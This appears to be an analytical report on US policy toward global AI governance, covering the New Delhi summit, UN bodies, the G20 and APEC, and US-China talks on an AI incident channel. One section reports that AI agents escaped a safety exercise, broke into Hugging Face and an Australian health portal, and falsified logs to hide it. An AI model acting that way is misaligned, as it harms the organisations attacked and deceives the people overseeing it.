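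Kratsios's speech did not win these concessions, which were already in a draft dated 10 February, ten days before he spoke. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) reproduces that draft, which is almost identical to the final text and includes the phrases about national sovereignty and "industry-led voluntary measures". American diplomats may have asked for them earlier, but India could easily have chosen them itself. It had co-hosted the Paris summit, as Hallam noted, and had seen the United States decline to sign the declaration there.

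American officials had not become friendlier to international rules. Vance had at least called for "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI, while Kratsios told governments not to join international efforts that were "purely symbolic" or that sacrificed self-determination. The United States still endorsed the declaration, which comes fairly close to being purely symbolic because it mostly takes note of voluntary projects. Relations with India may have contributed to that decision. The United States had signed two agreements with its host the day before, and refusing India's main summit text would have spoiled the occasion for no practical gain.

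### What the summit produced on severe risk

The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the declaration. In the section on "secure and trusted AI", the governments wrote only that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They also recognized the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary platform that collects technical tools, benchmarks and good practice. Testers might find it useful, but nobody assigned it a particular danger to address. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) described the declaration as cautious about risks ranging from misinformation to new pathogens, though the signatories named none of these risks.

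The side documents add little on catastrophic risk. In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, leading developers and several Indian companies agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test those systems better in under-represented languages and cultures. The testing could help with safety, since safeguards may work less well in some languages than in English, but its stated aim is to make models more reliable and accessible. Perrigo observed that the new commitments made no overt mention of the earlier summits' work on risk. They also include nothing like the companies' promise in Seoul to stop if a model proved too dangerous.

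People at the summit talked about AI's dangers a good deal outside the official texts. Bengio presented the safety report the United States had declined to sign. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that delegates had discussed national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that these subjects "didn't make it to the official outcome".

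Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, told AFP that because the United States had declined to endorse the Paris summit's declaration, its support for the New Delhi one showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved" and would not meaningfully protect the public. She is right that the New Delhi text contains no requests or requirements for American companies. But China and EU members also endorsed it, and some of them regulate AI heavily at home, so endorsing the text does not show that a government opposes regulation.

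The organisers wanted something different from a safety summit. S. Krishnan, the official in charge of India's technology ministry, said they had deliberately opened the event to the public to democratize it, and the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called it a "grand success". Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, welcomed a summit where people could credibly talk about happiness and welfare. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control, was surprisingly positive, telling AFP that "the most important thing is that there are any commitments at all". He wanted governments to build on them with binding legal commitments, a step Kratsios had rejected.

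Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment doubted that a summit could do much more. He told Perrigo that frontier AI comes almost entirely from the United States and, to a lesser extent, China, so other governments have little leverage to force a global conversation. On that view, safeguards on the most capable models depend far more on what the US government requires of American companies than on which declarations it signs.

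## What has the United States rejected at the UN, the G20 and APEC since 2025?

Since 2025 the United States has voted against appointing the members of a UN scientific panel on AI, asked the G20 not to create bodies to oversee the technology, and told APEC leaders that it will not allow any "globalist regulation" of it. Neither the UN panel nor the Global Dialogue that the General Assembly set up alongside it has the power to regulate. American officials object mainly to what such bodies might become. They have said less about the dangers of AI, and their remarks on them are mixed.

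### What the two UN bodies can do

World leaders promised to create both bodies in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The UN General Assembly set out the details in its resolution of 26 August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

| | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity for three years, at most two of any nationality | Governments and other interested groups |
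| Task | Summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Discuss cooperation and share good practice, for up to two days a year |
| Product | One "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year | A summary by the two co-chairs |
| Scope | Civilian AI only | Civilian AI only |

"Non-prescriptive" means the panel may describe a danger but may not tell governments what to do about it. Governments gave its members no power to demand data from developers or inspect models. The Dialogue is even more limited. Its participants talk for two days, and then the co-chairs (in 2026, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia) write up the discussion. Both bodies depend on existing UN resources and voluntary donations.

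Neither the Dialogue nor the panel has a specific mandate on catastrophic risk. Governments listed seven subjects for the Dialogue, and the closest to catastrophic risk are "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems and "robust human oversight". The panel has a broader scope that includes risks of every kind, but it covers only civilian AI, which excludes nuclear command systems.

The only step toward rules comes in 2027, when the Dialogue meets in New York. Its co-chairs will then hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, which will feed into the Assembly's review of the Compact. The Assembly may also decide during that review whether the two bodies should continue. The agreed priorities wouldn't be rules, but a government that wanted a treaty would probably start with a list like this.

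### The AI Action Plan and the speeches of September 2025

The administration had stated its objections a month before the Assembly acted, in the third part of its July 2025 AI Action Plan, which covers international diplomacy and security. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) quotes the main passage, which supports cooperation among "likeminded nations." In it, the administration complains that too many international efforts have promoted burdensome regulation, produced vague "codes of conduct" with cultural agendas at odds with American values, or come under the influence of Chinese companies that wanted to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

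The same part of the plan still called on the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

On 26 August the Assembly adopted the AI resolution without a vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the American delegate demanded a vote that day on a different text, about cooperation between the UN and a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it. The UN summary records no American statement on AI. The United States could have forced a vote on creating the panel and the Dialogue, but did not.

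Four weeks later, Trump proposed to the General Assembly that AI be used to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. He said he hoped the UN would play a constructive part. The treaty has no inspection system, so a reliable one would fill a gap, but Trump did not explain how it would work. He presented AI as a remedy for biological danger, which the ministers in Seoul had worried it could cause. Any serious system would have to examine what governments do in their own laboratories, which is much more intrusive than an annual scientific report.

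Kratsios addressed the Security Council on 24 September. He said the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to impose global governance on AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. The United States considered the UN the wrong place to manage the technology and preferred to work with like-minded countries. He also listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations he thought were holding back progress. That comes close to denying the gravest danger, and it is hard to reconcile with the US action plan, which called for testing whether models could help with weapons of mass destruction, unless he meant only human extinction or loss of control.

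The UN launched the Dialogue anyway on 25 September. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* called it a milestone for multilateral AI governance but noted that not all countries supported it.

### The vote on the panel's members

On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 experts whom Secretary-General António Guterres had recommended. Such appointments often pass without a vote, but the United States asked for one. The result was 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote.

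According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American delegate registered a "strong objection" to the panel "as currently constituted" and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

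The charge that the panel is an attempt to regulate AI doesn't fit its mandate. The point about core missions is also weaker than it looks, because an attack with an AI-designed pathogen would be a matter of peace and security. The Security Council had been discussing AI since 2023, and Biden's Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, chaired one of those discussions in 2024.

American allies did not join the United States in rejecting the panel. The EU welcomed it in a statement also made on behalf of Australia, Canada, Israel, South Korea, Ukraine and others. Ukraine's delegate said he had abstained because the expert nominated by Russia had ties to a large state-owned bank. According to Newsday, Guterres said the panel would supply "what's been missing", meaning independent science that every country could use whatever its technical capacity.

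The vote was the clearest formal step the United States has taken against an international AI body. It had no practical effect on the panel, which started work under Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. It was also not a general rejection of UN bodies, since at the same meeting the Assembly appointed an American, Paul Hanna, to the unit that inspects the UN system. Eight days later, Kratsios again rejected global governance in New Delhi.

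### A rival declaration, then Geneva

In June 2026 Under Secretary of State Helberg gave a more flexible account of the policy. He told an Atlantic Council audience that the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but was discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on "real-world harms" such as cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. He said the administration had not yet decided, Nextgov reported. The same week, Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily let the government review new models for security risks before release.

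On 25 June Helberg unveiled the Declaration on AI Opportunity at a Pax Silica summit in Washington. He said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". He proposed that countries pursue "innovation sovereignty", the freedom of their companies and researchers to contribute to the next breakthroughs alongside trusted partners, as an alternative to building every part of the technology at home. At the same event Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, said it was time to "dispel the myth of AI global governance" developing in the UN or in the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China has promoted.

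Landau said more than 20 countries supported the text, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The text seems to be the statement on an AI Opportunity Partnership that 35 nations reportedly signed, so his lower number may refer to an earlier stage. Either way, the United States had put its position on AI policy into a multilateral text without the UN.

The first full session of the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva eleven days later, on 6 July. Guterres told delegates that the meeting gave "every country a seat at the table", according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). In the written submissions before the session, governments were the only group that put capacity building first. Most other groups put safety first, so governments arrived less interested in catastrophic risk than most of the other groups.

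A week earlier, the panel had warned in a preliminary report that safeguards could not keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a copy of the UN's announcement. By 7 July the participants had called for an "inclusive, beneficial, and collaborative" system of global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), but they did not set one up.

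The United States took part at a low level, sending one Commerce Department official of assistant-secretary rank. No senior American appeared on the UN's list of featured guests, although a White House official spoke at another meeting the next day. These details come from 留白 (2026), *国际会议时间变了，“过去迁就美国，现在方便中国”*, an article on the Chinese news site Guancha that relays a Christian Science Monitor report. Guancha has an interest in the contrast with China's large delegation, but *The Internet Had a North Star* (Komaitis, 2026) is critical of both countries, describing them as "technically in the room" and reluctant to make multilateral commitments.

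American companies were less shy. After the Dialogue the UN launched a commission on spreading the benefits of AI, with executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft among its members and Marc Benioff of Salesforce among the people presenting it. Its mandate is practical and not regulatory, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*

### "A globalist scheme"

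Trump returned to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, after several leaders of American AI companies had called for a coordinated slowdown. He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and that he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported that he also promised to watch the technology closely "through the Department of Justice". That department is poorly suited to preventing a catastrophe, because prosecutors can punish a company or a criminal only after the fact, while the Commerce Department's testing centre would find out beforehand whether a model could help make a weapon.

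Earlier that day Guterres had warned of AI agents "going rogue". He asked the leading AI countries to share information on emerging safety risks and called for a multilateral framework to manage them, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

The Security Council met on AI the next day, with France in the chair. Kratsios repeated Trump's phrase almost exactly. He added that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", A News reported, which explains why US officials oppose even bodies that have no power. He said worries about control were "not a reason to pause" development or to constrain it with new global structures, though he did not call them groundless. He also said the United States had already acted to keep frontier AI advancing "safely and responsibly".

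He was answering some unusual witnesses. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, describe both men as asking governments for safeguards. Amodei had a specific list, which Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports. It overlaps with things the United States already does:

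| Amodei's request | Nearest thing the United States accepts |
|---|---|
| Agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons | The 1972 treaty, which bans developing the weapons by any method |
| Common standards for testing models | Voluntary guidance from the network of testing institutes |
| Stronger evaluation and verification | Voluntary testing by its own government |
| International reporting of serious safety incidents | A warning channel with China |

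The United States has mostly rejected the "common" and "international" parts of proposals on AI risk. Kratsios wanted governments to build their own expertise and cooperate only by sharing best practice. That same week, however, the administration agreed to a version of incident reporting with Xi.

### The G20 and APEC

The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026 and has used it to keep new institutions off the agenda. As the ministers' meeting in Chapel Hill opened on 1 September, it asked members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Stan calls the approach procedural because Washington was asking members not to set up anything that could write rules, rather than proposing rules of its own. Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. Altman and Jensen Huang of Nvidia attended in person and Elon Musk joined by video, which is unusual for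 a meeting of governments.

Language in a G20 communiqué can matter even without legal force, because national officials cite it when they act at home. The request came the same week that the chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, told G20 finance ministers that cyberattacks using AI were the most immediate threat to financial stability. If the United States wants to hear such warnings, it has some reason to value the bodies that issue them.

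On 19 November Trump told the APEC leaders in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". He added that the technology was "almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements", and that people had to be "very careful in managing those bad elements", according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He acknowledged danger more clearly than Vance did in Paris, but he did not name the bad elements, so it is unclear whether he meant pathogens, runaway systems or job losses.

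The G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The United States can block any endorsement of a new AI body there, but it needs the other members' agreement to rule one out. Britain takes over the presidency in 2027, and its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that he wants a single set of global standards to make AI development safe. The host writes the first draft of the declaration, so the American position will then be harder to defend.

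### Sovereignty

The United States mainly argues that each country should make its own rules. Kratsios told the Security Council that "the American people's representatives will legislate" for Americans and that other governments should do the same for their own people.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had already replied to this in September 2025. *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reports that he called it a "misrepresentation" to claim that the UN was getting into regulation, which he said stays with sovereign states. He is right about the two existing bodies. But the Secretary-General wants more than those bodies, and *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes the UN's effort as partly about considering "possible curbs" on the technology. The fear that the UN will drift into regulation therefore has some basis.

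It is unclear how far the drift could go, since the United States could stay out of any treaty and veto any Security Council decision. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in Geneva that agreement among 193 members was "almost impossible". The United States could still come under political pressure, but it faces that whether or not the panel exists.

The stronger reply is that AI disasters would cross borders. Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* points out that Kratsios did not explain how sovereignty would protect Americans from a pandemic started abroad with AI's help. The problem is worse for other countries. Kenya's parliament can ban a Californian model at home, but it cannot keep out a virus or make the developer test the model. Spain's delegate made the same point in February, saying that AI creates an interdependence demanding frameworks "that no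 State can build by itself". The American case would be easier to accept if Washington had strict rules of its own, but Kratsios described American legislation as still to come.

### Innovation

Trump and Helberg both argue that international rules would slow a technology that will make people richer. A badly designed rule could do this, and a global one would be harder to repeal than a national one.

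The September witnesses, Altman and Amodei, complicate the argument because they run two of the companies whose growth Trump wants to protect. Amodei said that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe, but that the risks were "bigger than any one company". The suspicion Vance expressed in Paris of large companies that ask for regulation would apply to both men.

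Much of the American case also rests on competition with China. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was leading "by a lot" and would keep it that way. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, Bengio's answer to the Council was that "the race is not a law of nature" and that companies had chosen it. He is right that they chose it, but no single company or country can safely assume that its rivals will stop when it does. That is an argument for the kind of agreement Kratsios opposes.

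### Tyrannical control

Kratsios had warned in New Delhi that policies built around fear of AI make "tyrannical control" more likely. His reasoning seems to be that a body strong enough to police every developer could also decide who may use the technology and for what. Some proposals would deserve that criticism, because verifying that nobody anywhere is training a dangerous model might require close surveillance of data centres, and many UN members are dictatorships.

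The company heads also feared domination but reached the opposite conclusion. Altman told the Council that "no one person or company or country" should be able to use the strongest models to impose its worldview on everyone else. He worried that a few laboratories in San Francisco would make the most important decisions without democratic control. To people outside the United States, domination may seem more likely if one country leads "by a lot" and answers to nobody. Guterres makes a similar case for the Dialogue, arguing that most countries have had little say over rules that affect them.

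### Chinese influence

The Action Plan's complaint about Chinese companies has support outside the administration. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, writes in *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action plans* that China uses UN-led mechanisms to steer global AI governance toward its own model of state control. Chinese Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the Security Council in 2025 that the UN should play "a central role".

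China would struggle to influence the scientific panel, because it can have at most two of the 40 members. Standards bodies are a better example of the problem. During the Geneva meetings the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that sets technical standards, announced a working group on standards for trustworthy AI agents. According to the agency official 留白 cites, the American government had approved the group's creation but had not joined it. If the worry is that Chinese companies will write the standards, staying out seems unlikely to prevent that. Linda Bonyo, who runs a legal technology organisation in Kenya, said organisers there used to hold online meetings in the afternoon so that Americans could attend, and now hold them in the morning to suit China.

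Chinese officials and state media reject the American account. Ambassador Fu Cong told the Council that countries should be free to choose which AI technology they use, according to Financial Express' *AI leaders warn UN over 'killer robots'*. His remark sounds like a criticism of American pressure not to buy Chinese systems. *Why the US shows little interest in global AI governance* (2026), in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, argues that Washington knows about AI's risks but worries more about losing its dominance, and that it prefers a small group it can lead over institutions where everyone votes. The newspaper has obvious motives, but Pax Silica and the Declaration on AI Opportunity fit the description fairly well. The article also suggested that the two countries start with notification of major AI incidents, which they agreed to do two months later.

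## Why is the United States discussing AI dangers with China?

The United States and China build nearly all of the most capable AI models, and an accident with one country's system could look like an attack to the other. American officials give this as a main reason for talking to Beijing. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. By early December, neither government seems to have announced that the channel was working, and it was unclear whether the November round of talks had taken place.

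### From Beijing in May to Washington in September

The best-documented result of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 is the Board of Trade, a joint body for tariff cuts and market access. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) also lists better communication on AI risks among the results of the May and September summits, but does not say which summit produced it. In July, a Chinese state newspaper was still suggesting that the two countries start by notifying each other of major AI incidents, so they had probably not agreed to do that in May.

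AI came up again in the trade talks that Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, held in the United States just before Xi's state visit. Bessent called the meeting "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides held their first dialogue on AI there (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Biden's officials had already discussed AI with Chinese officials in Geneva in 2024, so it was the first only of Trump's second term.

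The White House and the State Department led the American side in Geneva. Now the Treasury leads, and the AI talks run through the trade consultations. Scott Bessent and He Lifeng meet often, which helps, but a tariff dispute could now delay talks about AI accidents.

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published the American account of the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China published its account through its foreign ministry and in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The two governments described the results in similar terms, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. They were much further apart after Shenzhen.

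| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Trade talks before the Washington summit | A "very successful" meeting on trade and AI | A first dialogue on AI, within the trade consultations |
| Washington, 23–25 September | A channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | A channel for incidents and a "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November |
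| Shenzhen, 19 November | Bessent, on television: humans should always be involved in military decisions | The two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control |

The main difference in September was over what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", but Chinese officials kept calling it artificial intelligence. The difference matters little in itself, but it is a reason to be careful with one government's account of what both have agreed.

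The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The presidents also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which is separate from the AI channel.

### What the channel is for

Bessent gave the fullest American explanation in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times reported him saying that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also said the dialogue had begun at Trump's direction, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report of the speech by the Russian state agency Sputnik.

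If AI agents that an American company was testing got onto the internet and broke into a Chinese electricity supplier's computers, Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from the United States, perhaps in a week when the two governments were already arguing about Taiwan. They couldn't tell from the traffic whether anybody had ordered it. A working channel between the governments would let an American official tell Beijing that the agents were loose, which company built them and how to block them. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher whom The Straits Times cites, said of recent break-ins by agents that if one had involved American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government could have assured the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

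The recipient would still have to believe the warning. A government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, so the warning is most convincing if it arrives before the recipient has noticed anything.

In late September, Bessent said only that the talks "could" cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, which paraphrases him. These dangers are close to the severe risks the Seoul ministers identified, and by including loss of control Bessent went further than the G7 texts of Trump's second term.

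In November he added that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would be new, because China does not belong to the network of government testing institutes that the United States founded. It would also be limited, because the most important tests are dangerous to share even with allies. Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, thinks the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. An agreed list of such duties would be the kind of international rule that Washington has opposed elsewhere.

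### The break-ins of mid-2026

In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. They tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. OpenAI concluded on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, that its agents were probably responsible, according to the company's August technical report. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

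With the two break-ins, loss of control went from a laboratory finding to something that had happened to real organisations, one of them in another country. Neither was a dispute between the United States and China, and nobody seems to have been physically hurt. The four-day delay is also a problem for a warning channel, because the American government cannot warn Beijing about an escape until the developer has traced it to its own agents.

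The break-ins probably explain why the presidents agreed in September on an incident channel in particular, rather than why they were discussing AI at all. The timing fits, Bessent mentioned uncontrollable agents, and VOA's experts treat the break-ins as the model for what the channel should handle. However, the official accounts of the summit do not appear to name any incident as the reason for the agreement. The two governments had already discussed the risks of AI under Biden, and Bessent's list included biological weapons, though no similar incident had prompted that.

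### What the governments have not settled

Public statements do not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Several outside experts have described the choices that remain:

- **What triggers a warning.** Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An incident like the Australian one would meet Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count.
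- **Who operates it.** Triolo thinks the channel needs technical staff, either in existing safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. In Washington the natural home would be the Commerce Department's testing centre, if it can find the money and staff.
- **What the two sides share.** Triolo said the channel's durability depends on how well it protects sensitive information. A useful warning might reveal what a model can do and which safeguard failed, and each government would be giving that to its main rival.

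Sisson also distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks using AI. A warning channel suits accidents much better, because a government that had launched an attack would not want to report it, although its rival might use the channel to ask what was happening.

Triolo's most demanding condition is that both countries first require their own major AI companies to report serious incidents. Biden's cancelled order had covered test results, not incidents. The president dislikes regulation but may therefore need some for his agreement with Xi to work.

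Chinese officials have also given few details. On 8 October a reporter asked the foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to the responsible Chinese department, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn.

### What Bessent said about military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. In the Chinese account reported by Global Times, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". He did not mention weapons or armed forces in that passage. The American government had still not published its own account the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

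That day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes all three statements.

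The two wordings differ, since a drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break a rule about "any" military decision but might comply with one about "major" operations. Bessent also did not explain what counts as involvement. Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. An officer who approves a list of a thousand targets is involved in the decision, at least on a loose reading.

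Neither government appears to have published such a text. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding was not in any written statement after the talks, and Volný confirms that the Chinese foreign ministry named no limits on military systems. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint statement in Shenzhen. Its subjects included UN reform, nuclear risk reduction, energy supplies and the jurisdiction of international courts, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The newspaper does not mention any reference to AI, though a passage on nuclear risk would have been a natural place for one.

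The evidence for the understanding between Trump and Xi on human control of military AI is weaker than it was in Lima in 2024, when both governments published nearly the same sentence on nuclear weapons. Bessent was in the room, which makes him a good witness, but he was also presenting the understanding as one of the major achievements of Trump's trip. Xi may well have agreed with the general idea, since it fits what he said about human control, but it is unclear whether he thought he was making a promise about the Chinese armed forces. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

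If Bessent's account is right, this is the closest the Trump administration has come to accepting an international rule on AI, because it would restrict how both countries use the technology. The same month, at a conference of governments, the United States was resisting rules on autonomous weapons with little or no human oversight. The administration seems willing to tell Xi privately roughly what it refuses to put in a signed agreement with a hundred other countries.

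Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that he agreed with the two presidents, but that commanders under wartime pressure could start relying on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He fears that AI mistakes will kill people repeatedly "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He also said there were still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and that governments should develop them in advance.

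### Did the November round take place?

In September the two governments said their next exchange would be in November, and on 21 November the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that they had settled on the 27th. Their teams were preparing the agenda and the list of participants through the trade consultations. There is no public confirmation that the meeting took place, and no report of one on that day seems to have appeared by early December.

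The presidents' discussion of AI in Shenzhen does not seem to have been the round that officials had in mind, though officials might say that it kept their promise. The newspaper treated the session on the 27th as a separate event. Caixin's caption to Abiri's article, five days after the presidents met, also described the next dialogue as scheduled for November.

The lack of an announcement is usually weak evidence that talks did not happen, but it is slightly stronger here because the two governments have publicised similar meetings. China's Commerce Ministry announced the first talks of the Board of Trade's agriculture group the day after they ended on 24 November, according to A News. The Korea Times gives dates for two meetings between the armed forces that month, one in Washington on crisis communications and one in Shanghai on unsafe encounters at sea. The AI talks may have taken place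 without an announcement, but a postponement seems at least as likely.

### The chip curbs

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power from chips they are not allowed to buy. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

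Bessent saw no conflict between the curbs and the talks. He told CNBC that competition had "nothing to do" with keeping a human involved in major military operations. He also said American laboratories had to keep their lead because that lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

The United States can hold these talks while keeping its curbs on China. It ran a hotline with the Soviet Union while the two countries were building weapons to use against each other, and a country especially needs to hear about its rival's accidents. But the curbs limit what the talks can achieve. Chinese officials who think Washington wants to hold back their AI industry have little reason to explain how they test their best models, and American officials will worry about helping a competitor. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former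 National Security Council official, said China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

So far Xi has not let the dispute damage the relationship. He met Trump at Shenzhen airport, and according to the Chinese account both sides promised more cooperation on AI. But the trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats in the new Congress to push for stricter chip controls. Because the AI talks depend on the trade consultations, the end of the truce or stricter chip controls could interrupt the AI talks.

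### Why Beijing and not the UN?

The talks are bilateral because the administration prefers to deal with governments directly. No one can outvote the United States in a two-country meeting, and it can leave whenever it likes. Bilateral talks are also less likely to drift toward global governance, which was Kratsios's worry at the UN. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said on 1 December that Trump wanted to be open to "potentially bargain and make a deal of some kind" with China. A practical argument for talking to China is that most UN members have no frontier developers, so a warning from them would be of little use, while a warning from China might be vital.

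Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the talks an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, and said in the same answer that the UN should have a central role in governing the technology. China can therefore present the talks as a step toward the system that Trump rejects. The two governments do not need to resolve this disagreement as long as the talks are limited to warnings and exchanges of practice.

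Alarm at the break-ins explains why Washington chose to discuss AI better than a preference for bilateral deals does, since it could have talked to Beijing about tariffs and left AI out. Bessent has listed specific dangers and returned to the subject several times. Chan suggests that Trump's confidence in the American lead also makes it easier for him to approve the talks.

Despite the alarm, the Trump administration has not built the mandatory reporting system that Triolo thinks the channel requires, which is unsurprising given Trump's reluctance to add guardrails.

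The sceptical explanation is that presidents who plan to meet four times in a year need something to announce, and a dialogue on AI risk requires no concessions on chips or tariffs. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called the risk conversation "low-hanging fruit", although he was recommending it. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University warned against "excessive illusions" about what summits can change. McGuire thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on, but that talks can still help each government understand the risks.

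The break-ins are probably why the presidents took up AI dangers, but the slow progress since September fits the sceptical explanation better. Officials have mostly spoken about the dialogue shortly before or after a summit, with little sign of work in between. Each government could name an office for its end of the channel without a treaty or a new law, but neither seems to have announced one more than two months after the Washington summit.
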